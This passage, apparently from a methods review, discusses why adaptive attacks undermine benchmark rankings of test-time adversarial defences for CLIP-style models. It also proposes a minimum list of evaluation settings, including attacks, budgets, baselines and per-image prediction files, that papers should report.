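where $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack $a$ produces within the budget. True robust accuracy can only be lower. If it were lower by the same amount for every defence, the ranking would still be right, but the amount depends on how well the attacks in $S$ happen to suit each defence. In Su and Balogh's tests, adaptive attacks took 15 points from TTC and 69 from ATAC. No constant correction would have predicted both.

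Writing such an attack takes judgement, because someone has to work out which step of the defence blocks the gradient, find a smooth substitute for it, and decide when further effort is pointless. The attack that broke ATAC aligned the shifts produced by flips and rotations, so adding it to a standard set of attacks would help only against defences closely related to ATAC. Developers could also adjust a detector until it caught every attack in a fixed set. BaP already has a similar problem, since its trigger comes from the attack used to test it.

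A benchmark can still standardise other parts of the evaluation, including the threat model, the test images, the budget and the form in which developers release their code. It can also revise its results after publication. RobustBench accepts outside evaluations that lower a model's robust accuracy and marks entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. A similar register for test-time defences could list the lowest accuracy recorded for each defence, along with the attack used and the date. Readers could then distinguish defences that nobody had tried to break from those that had survived several attempts.

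### A minimum list of settings

Each disagreement described here would have been easy to explain, or would not have arisen, if both papers had stated the following for their own method and for every baseline:

- the exact pretrained weights, the input size, and how the software resizes images
- the training images, the training budget, the number of attack steps and the number of passes through the data
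- every attack by name, with its loss, number of steps, step size and random starts, and which parts of AutoAttack ran
- whether the attacker computed gradients through the whole defended system
- the test budget, and whether it applies before or after resizing
- the number of images from each dataset, the class texts, and the results for each dataset next to the accuracy of guessing
- undefended CLIP's clean and robust accuracy from the same script
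- the denominator of any success rate
- the number of runs and the spread between them
- which baseline figures the authors measured and which they copied, with the source and the settings of each

A test of an image generator needs some different entries:

- the model version, number of denoising steps, guidance scale and random seeds
- the prompts or their source, and whether they name the concept
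- the number of pictures per prompt, and whether one success is enough
- the judge, its threshold, the categories that count, and its error rates on a hand-labelled sample
- the undefended model's rate on the same prompts

The most useful addition would be a file with one line per test image, giving the true label and the predictions before and after each attack. Even for 16 datasets, the file would be a small download. A reader could use it to leave out PCAM, restrict a comparison to the datasets two papers share, count the images whose predictions an attack changed from wrong to right, and calculate a success rate using the other paper's denominator.
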